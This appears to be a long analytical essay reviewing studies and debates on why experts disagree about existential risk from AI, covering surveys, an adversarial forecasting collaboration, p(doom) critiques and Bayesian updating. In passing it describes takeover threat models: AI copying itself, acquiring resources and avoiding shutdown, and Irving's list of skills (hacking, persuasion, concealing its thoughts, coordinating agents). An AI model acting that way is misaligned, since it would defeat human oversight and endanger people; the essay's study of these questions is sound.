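The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is one example. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, without first finding a general principle of safety. He expects people to build systems as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and then build smarter ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more while it modifies itself.

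The models found seven disagreements between them, of which three were roots:

- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Can many good AI systems stop the rogue ones, so that people can recover from a failure? (a causal claim)
- Does the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to a danger that allows no second chance? (a present fact)

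The other four disagreements, including the clash between the turbojet and the perpetual motion machine, all derived from the first root. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Their arguments contain 23 premises, of which 12 are present facts and 3 are forecasts, so the baseline for this pair is 52% facts and 13% forecasts. Facts and forecasts each actually supplied a third of the roots.

The example also shows how much judgment goes into the sorting. In the second and third roots, LeCun's claims conflict with the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that existential risks allow no second chance, so one could fairly count the two roots as one disagreement. The models labelled that premise a present fact, although it is about something that has not happened. Someone can also accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and still think the risk is manageable, as airline passengers do with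 jet engines. So LeCun and Yampolskiy may partly disagree about how much safety is enough, which isn't among the three roots.

The most important assumption is the baseline. People often cite a fact because they expect their opponents to accept it, so facts would probably cause less than their share of disagreement in almost any argument. Consistent with this, present facts fell 20 to 27 percentage points below the baseline in all three debates that Koçak and colleagues examined, while causal claims were above it in all three. Forecasts are more informative. They were far above the baseline for extinction and jobs but close to it for relationships, where speakers disagreed more about what a good human connection is.

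The sample is also smaller than 7,526 pairs suggests, because all of them come from fewer than 200 conclusions. The researchers allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions rather than the pairs. This gave a plausible range of 6 to 17 percentage points for the excess of causal disagreements and 11 to 19 for the excess of disagreements about forecasts, so neither looks like chance.

The low share for values is harder to trust. Speakers rarely state what they take for granted, and the models had to infer more than 40% of the evaluations in the data. The models could supply only what an argument needed to make sense. Two doctoral students approved 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they compared them with model-written summaries. They did not check the later steps, in which models decided which premises conflicted and why.

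One host also chose all the guests. Some pairs compare a remark from 2018 with one from 2026, and none of the data is recent enough to reflect the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Finally, the researchers stress that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

### Two months of structured argument

A transcript doesn't show whether people would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested that directly in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article about the project in 2025.

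The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed. In an earlier tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The size of the gap between the groups therefore results from the recruiting and can't show how common either view is.

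Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would not count.

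| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
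| Year by which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical participants on the central question shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio between their estimates fell from 250 to about 167, a reduction of only 7% on a log scale. Not all of this change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said the reason was how seriously politicians and the public had begun to take AI, soon after GPT-4 came out. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

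Opponents in other fields often keep their views too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. At least some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI participants were arguing about an event that might happen decades later.

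Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of movement in participants' views. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched well. For example, both sides reported that sceptics think extinction would take many separate failures, killing everyone is very hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical.

#### What they thought would change their minds

The participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would be answered by 2030. The staff chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer ones, looking for cruxes about events that were reasonably likely to happen and important if they did.

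Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect they found with a hypothetical person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, the person's estimate of the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely they are, has to equal the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), because anyone who expects to be more worried on average after learning the outcome should be more worried already.

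This rule limits how far a sceptic can expect their estimate to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Many of the sceptics therefore had to predict that they would stay sceptical, whatever the crux.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a group like it, would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned would be reassured if it didn't. But participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Several answers together might narrow it further, but nobody asked the participants about combinations.

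The two sides mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about whether lethal technologies were being developed or an AI was actually seeking power in a harmful way. Near-term economic effects and most gains in AI capability, which take up much of the public argument, would not have changed either side's views much. One of the more informative questions was whether people the participants respected would change their minds.

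The researchers also suspected that participants would interpret the same event differently depending on their existing beliefs. Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in seem to support this. The break-in looks like the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics asked for, but LeCun and Yudkowsky drew very different lessons from it.

#### A disagreement about when

The two sides nearly agreed about the danger over a thousand years, putting it at 30% and 40%. They also agreed that AI would very probably surpass people at most kinds of thinking by 2100. But their estimates of when AI would replace people as the main force in the world differed by 405 years. This suggests that many of the sceptics doubt that the danger will come soon more than they doubt that it exists, as Williams found of the best public sceptical arguments.

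However, some of the convergence comes from a change in the question. The thousand-year question also covered milder disasters, such as a halving of the population or average well-being below 4 out of 10. Spread evenly over the millennium, the sceptics' 30% would be about 3.5% per century (1 − 0.7^0.1), nearly thirty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe by 2100. So they must expect the risk to grow later, or mostly have the milder disasters in mind, or both, and the published medians don't show which.

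The sceptics were not complacent either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Do the unworried know the arguments?

People who worry about AI risk often suspect that those who don't haven't studied the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics and just under a tenth safety researchers. Participants said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk and how well they knew certain technical terms.

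The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are tendencies, and some people gave answers from both clusters. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

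Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival. Some 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

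Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the terms. Joining an AI safety programme could also produce both, because participants learn the vocabulary and gain worried colleagues. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work.

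The survey included an experiment, which can separate cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. The warnings produced no clear change in opinion. The test was weak, since the passages were short and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. But it is the only part of the study that directly tests whether exposure causes concern, and its result doesn't support that idea.

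The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics are stronger evidence against the idea that researchers are unworried about AI because they don't know the arguments. These sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the case for danger to the researchers' satisfaction, and ended with a risk estimate of 0.12%. Ignorance doesn't explain why the best-informed sceptics are unworried, but it may still explain why some other researchers are, since this group was small and selected for its scepticism.

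### Asking about extinction, or asking what worries people

Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions of how many fear extinction. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents saw slightly different versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

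*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The survey had 4,260 responses, and 3,718 people answered its open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

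The team sorted the answers by hand, and Karanam, its main coder, describes the process in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Karanam says that subjective judgment shaped the categories, and that the figure for existential risk is incomplete because a larger group wrote about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified safety fears for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, but the true total is probably lower, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Somewhere between 3% and 12% of respondents therefore put a danger of roughly this kind first.

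Karanam's title continues "Our survey suggests not", but the survey question doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation as the top worry, because it is already happening. Nearly everyone could be somewhat worried about extinction even if only 3.4% name it first. But 5% is an enormous probability for the death of everyone, and if half of all researchers really believed it, one might expect more than a few in a hundred to mention it first. The answers to the open question therefore give some reason to think that many researchers do not firmly believe the probabilities they give.

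#### The dispute over the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction as the survey did promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that many respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone.

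Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. She answers critics in more detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so worried people had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so unconcerned people did not quit in disgust. Half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. The median answer was 5% both for the whole group and for people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

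That last result also fits poorly with the idea that ignorance explains the lack of concern, since the people who had thought least about the subject were no less concerned than the rest. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

These replies answer the charge that the wrong people responded better than they answer Dietterich's complaint about what the questions suggest to readers. Grace points out that several versions of the question got similar answers, but every version mentioned extinction, so the comparison can't show what people would say if nobody had raised it. Dietterich's point about assumed machines is weaker here, because the three questions about extinction or disempowerment that Grace quotes don't assume them.

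Grace also discusses an earlier study in which researchers gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, this has happened only once, that people who mean a tiny number would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%, and that many respondents gave much higher figures. These are fair reasons not to discard the 5%, but they don't make it a measurement, and she herself recommends treating such answers as rough estimates.

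AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, because the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some written comments suggest the share is low. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstate what the respondents said.

O'Donovan and colleagues in London object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as oracles and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace replies to this kind of criticism that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are better than unstated ones.

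Grace also criticises the London survey for its response rate, which she puts at 4%, compared with 15% for her own. The London team reports 7.6%. Both figures for the London survey are right, since 7.6% of the people invited began it and about 4.3% were included in the analysis. By either measure, more than 90% of those invited are missing, and the London team acknowledges that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

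### Where the designs agree and where they clash

The podcast study and the adversarial collaboration both find that participants disagree mostly about what AI will do and how fast, rather than about the present situation. The London survey gives this some support. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), so people's expectations about AI seem to influence their worries about it.

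Koçak and colleagues also cite the collaboration as independent evidence that the disagreement is not mainly moral. This evidence is weak because the institute asked participants for the probability of a carefully defined event, and people with different moral views can give the same answer.

Two of the studies independently found much the same disagreement. Field's respondents split over whether AI is a tool or an agent. Koçak and colleagues catalogued the causal stories that podcast guests told. The most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists answered that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than produced by evolution. If this disagreement underlies many of the others, it helps explain why single pieces of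 news change so few minds.

The studies differ on whether research can settle the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues describe the roots of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement as "three specific, researchable questions". The participants in the collaboration spent two months looking for such questions, and one of the best they found would be expected to close about 5% of the gap by 2030. Both may be right, because a researchable question can still take decades to answer. But if AI progresses as fast as the concerned participants expect, an answer that takes decades will come too late.

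They also differ on how much values matter. The podcast study compared optimists and pessimists on the same topic, so it could easily miss disputes about which topic deserves attention. In one pair, the economist Paul Krugman said that current automation is no worse a threat than past shifts, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. The models classified the two conclusions as conflicting but found no conflicting premises, since Krugman was arguing about automation and Ng about priorities. Much of the public argument is about priorities, including the London team's case for concentrating on harms that people already face. Choosing between a likely harm now and a possible catastrophe later partly depends on what people value, so the 11% share for evaluations probably understates how much values divide the commentators.

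## Can a danger that has never happened be reasoned about?

Every p(doom) is an estimate of the probability of something that has never happened. After Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%, the economist Harford (2026) asked in *The problem with P(doom)*, "why not just make up a number". Harford was joking, but his question raises a serious objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor had worked out in detail two years earlier.

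### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government owes a justification to the people it restricts. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act before seeing their evidence. Similarly, a forecaster who wants a government to stop companies from releasing AI models openly should be able to justify the forecast to the people the restriction would harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability, and argue that none works for extinction by AI.

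One way to estimate a danger is to count past cases. An insurer judges a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes judgment, but for car insurance the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, people have proposed classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

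Another way to reason about an unprecedented danger is to calculate from a tested model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin farming worldwide. The probability of such a disaster can therefore be well founded even though humanity has never experienced one. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it would match the human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and the estimates don't address whether people could control AGI.

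That leaves personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves: a quarter gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

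A good record on other questions might be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill at estimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. If the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher on a standard scoring rule.

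This set-up makes the task harder than it needs to be. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them in similar ways, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. No one could answer anywhere near that many in a career, so the conclusion still holds for telling 1% from one in a million. It matters less for someone like Irving, whose estimate is 50%, because a person who regularly gave 50% to things that never happened would soon have a bad record. The more serious problem with large estimates is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to superintelligence.

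Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates of the risk. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who believe the same. One common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens, but hardly any penalty for giving 1% to something that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

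They accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, but they object to basing public policy on these particular estimates. In their view, governments should choose policies that work across a range of possible risks and that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the danger. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a policy that works across a range of risks should also work if the risk is high.

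Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to treat "10%" as a measurement, but these are not reasons to think the true risk is small. Narayanan's later defence of AI as normal technology doesn't depend on a number.

### Does not knowing make the danger remote?

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the arguments as well as the numbers. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He also distrusts arguing about the subject. He thinks destruction is easier to describe than all the ways a society might hold together, so people who keep imagining the future grow gloomier without learning anything.

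Some of Cowen's readers would say that nobody should board a plane if they have no idea whether it can land. Cowen replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period in which Americans enjoyed physical safety and no radical technological change is ending anyway, and a country that holds back may get the upheaval without the benefits. He welcomes AI alignment research and has funded some of it. But in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argues that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power.

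The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of inferring "it will be fine" from "nobody knows what will happen". He asks readers to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they would not find that reassuring.

Alexander then considers three arguments that might justify taking comfort from the uncertainty. The first is that inventions have never destroyed humanity, so the base rate is near zero. Someone could reply that more intelligent species of early humans repeatedly wiped out the species before them, which would put the base rate near 100%. Alexander uses that comparison only to show that the choice of comparison needs its own argument, much as Narayanan and Kapoor say about reference classes. The second argument is that extinction is one outcome among a hundred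 and so has a 1% chance, but anyone can make extinction look as unlikely as they please by inventing more outcomes. The third is that a claim counts as false until someone proves it. In response, Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

He is right on the main point. Cowen's "distant possibility" is a low estimate, and an agnostic has no basis for one. Cowen also expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make.

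But Alexander makes a similar mistake when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Someone with no information could then give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone immortal" and "AI changes very little". At most one of these can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't produce a number, high or low. Alexander's own estimate of 33% came from thinking about the question at length, so it is only as trustworthy as that thinking.

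Two of Cowen's points still stand after the exchange. Many vivid stories about ruin are weak evidence that ruin is likely, and slowing down has its own dangers, which belong in any comparison. Neither point justifies going ahead at full speed, since a society can also develop AI more slowly or more carefully.

### A number as betting odds

Even when no past cases support it, a figure like 33% has a standard meaning, which is the bets a person would be willing to make. Someone with a credence of 10% regards 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, or odds of 9 to 1 against. Patel reads his guests' figures this way. A person can have betting odds on an unprecedented disaster, just as a bookmaker can offer odds on a final between two teams that have never met.

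This meaning also makes some sets of beliefs unreasonable. Suppose someone gives 30% to human extinction by 2100 and 80% to human survival. That person would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if humans go extinct and 80 cents for one that pays $1 if they survive. The pair would cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1 whatever happens. Credences have to follow the rules of probability to avoid such guaranteed losses, but following the rules doesn't make them accurate. Giving extinction 99% and survival 1% is consistent, and so is the reverse.

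Careless forecasters lose money when they bet on ordinary events, but nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. A sceptic and a worried person can try to get around this by having the sceptic pay $100 now and get back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. If the worried person puts the chance of extinction within those ten years at 50%, the expected repayment is $100, so the deal looks fair.

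However, repaying $200 for $100 after ten years is also an ordinary loan at about 7% a year, which many people unworried about AI would accept. The terms depend on interest rates and whether the borrower can be trusted, as well as on beliefs about AI. A stated p(doom) therefore describes bets that nobody can properly place, and a speaker who gives a careless estimate mainly risks their reputation.

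Bets on earlier milestones can be settled, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting those. But a question precise enough to settle may no longer be the one people care about. The forecasting site Metaculus once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn little from it, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

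### Ranges, and arguments without a number

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can have very different implications for a policymaker, depending on how sound the evidence is and how much reasonable people could differ. People also interpret the figures differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

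One remedy is to give a range instead of a single figure. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is easy to control, in which case the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control, in which case the risk is 50%. The average is about 5% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%), although this person doesn't think the risk is 5% in either case. A government weighing expected costs and benefits today should use the average. But the two separate estimates show that nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that control is hard, so it would be very valuable to find out whether it is.

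Commentators can also weigh arguments without giving an overall number. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, sorts them into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people first, the next holds the common replies, and the third holds responses to those replies. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, Gowers argued that AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants. He now describes his arguments that day as little more than bottom-layer ones. He says people who dismiss the danger for such reasons need answers to the common replies.

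Gowers is too uncertain to defend any particular view of the risk, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because the stakes are so high. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, reasons that even if mathematicians reduced the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Deciding how much effort the problem deserves therefore still requires a probability, although a rough one may be enough.

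An argument can establish a lot without a p(doom), as a public exchange between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker shows. Pinker had written that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He wrote that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

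Alexander's reply is a good reason to expect AI to surpass people. But it doesn't establish how far or how fast, and the need for experiments could limit both. It also doesn't show that surpassing people leads to disaster. Pinker returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

If people start from different guesses, one might hope that evidence would bring them together. It can, but often slowly. The rule for updating is simplest with odds:

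odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an observation is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who started at 10% had odds of 1 to 9, and the observation doubles them to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Someone who started at 50% goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. Both now think the danger is more likely, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to about 48.

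The table adds someone who starts at 0.12%, the final estimate of the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's two-month collaboration.

| Credence at the start | After one such observation | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.24% | 4% | 55% |
| 10% | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |

After five observations, the person who started at 10% has nearly caught up with the one who started at 50%, but the sceptic is still at 4% and needs ten observations to pass 50%. They all followed the same rule and saw the same evidence.

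The table also rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that the observations are independent, but ten articles about the same break-in are not ten pieces of evidence. The second is that everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio, which is often what they dispute. Someone who blames the Hugging Face break-in on bad security may think it equally likely whether or not AI is an existential danger, so the ratio is 1 and a credence of 10% stays at 10%. Someone who sees the break-in as a case of agents seeking resources may think it three times as likely if the danger is real, and move from 50% to 75%. They now disagree more than before, although both did the arithmetic correctly.

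### What Irving thinks people can learn in time

Disagreement about likelihood ratios also helps explain why Irving doubts that the basic debates will end before it is too late. In his October 2026 essay in *Time*, he writes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He compares the odds of survival to a coin flip and says they depend on what AI can do, what it is motivated to do, and how people act.

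On the first of these, he argues that an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, according to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026). It would need to take over computers and move between them by hacking, persuade people to act on its behalf, conceal its thoughts, and plan and coordinate with other agents. Irving says these skills are very close to the ones AI companies deliberately train for. This supports the claim that companies will build systems capable of great harm, but not the claim that those systems would want to cause it.

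Irving explained his concern about motives in a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The leading companies plan to train models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models, and monitor them all closely. Irving thinks this could work. But all the evidence comes from models that still fall short of people in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" when models surpass their supervisors.

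He gave Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022, as an example of how training can fail to carry over to new tasks. It had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when the team also trained it on poetry, it wrote racist poems.

Under the updating rule, today's well-behaved models are reassuring only if good behavior now is more likely from an AI that will stay safe than from one that will later turn dangerous. If both kinds would behave equally well while they were weak, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing more well-behaved models should not change anyone's credence. That assumption is extreme, and people who find today's models reassuring can reasonably reject it. But both sides need a view about how behavior changes as AI becomes more capable, which nobody can yet observe directly.

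Irving also points out that developers can try again if a model turns out weaker than they hoped, but may not get the chance if a superintelligence turns out to have the wrong aims.

He still thinks researchers can learn something beforehand. Resolution, his organisation, plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that imitate the problem of supervising something more capable than its supervisor. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety, but a useful result might be that one family of training methods works while another fails against a particular obstacle. Even a failure would help, because it could show a company what to abandon or give governments a reason to slow down. However, this approach assumes that results from small experiments will carry over to a real superintelligence, and Irving distrusts the companies' plans because they rely on the same kind of assumption.

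The risk depends partly on how many of the unresolved debates would have to turn out badly, so he can't get 50% just from the fact that they are unresolved. But his case for a pause doesn't require that exact figure. He told Reed that people have barely begun to use the AI models that already exist, so the economy would keep benefiting from them even if companies trained no new ones for ten years. He admits that stronger models would do more. If he is right that we would lose fairly little by pausing, a risk much lower than 50% could justify it.

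### Three popular arguments against worrying

Much public scepticism does not address these questions about evidence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three arguments common in the press, wrote each out as premises and a conclusion, and tested the steps. They reject all three in their ambitious forms. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. That affiliation is a reason to check the reasoning as well as the verdicts.

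The *Distraction Argument* holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation, biased systems and lost privacy. Supposedly, it feeds hype and investment, and lets executives and politicians talk about the future instead. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although some trade-offs are possible. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite work by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as concern about extinction rose.

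Their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show what happened to public attention after September 2026. And even a sound version of the argument would show only that people talk about extinction too much, not that the danger isn't real.

According to the *Argument from Human Frailty*, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. Society already has reasons to curb these, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument depends on what counts as a failing. If only familiar vices count, some disasters might involve none, for example if separate teams each acted sensibly but made discoveries that were dangerous in combination. If every human contribution to a disaster counts, the premise is true of any technology and so is uninformative about AI. Finding out which failings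 matter most might also require studying the disasters. They accept that dealing with ordinary failings would reduce many risks from AI, but not that it would make research on superintelligence unnecessary.

According to the *Checkpoints for Intervention Argument*, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker put it most briefly in his book *Enlightenment Now*, where his advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from malicious use. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that until the whole economy was automated, an AI would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen.

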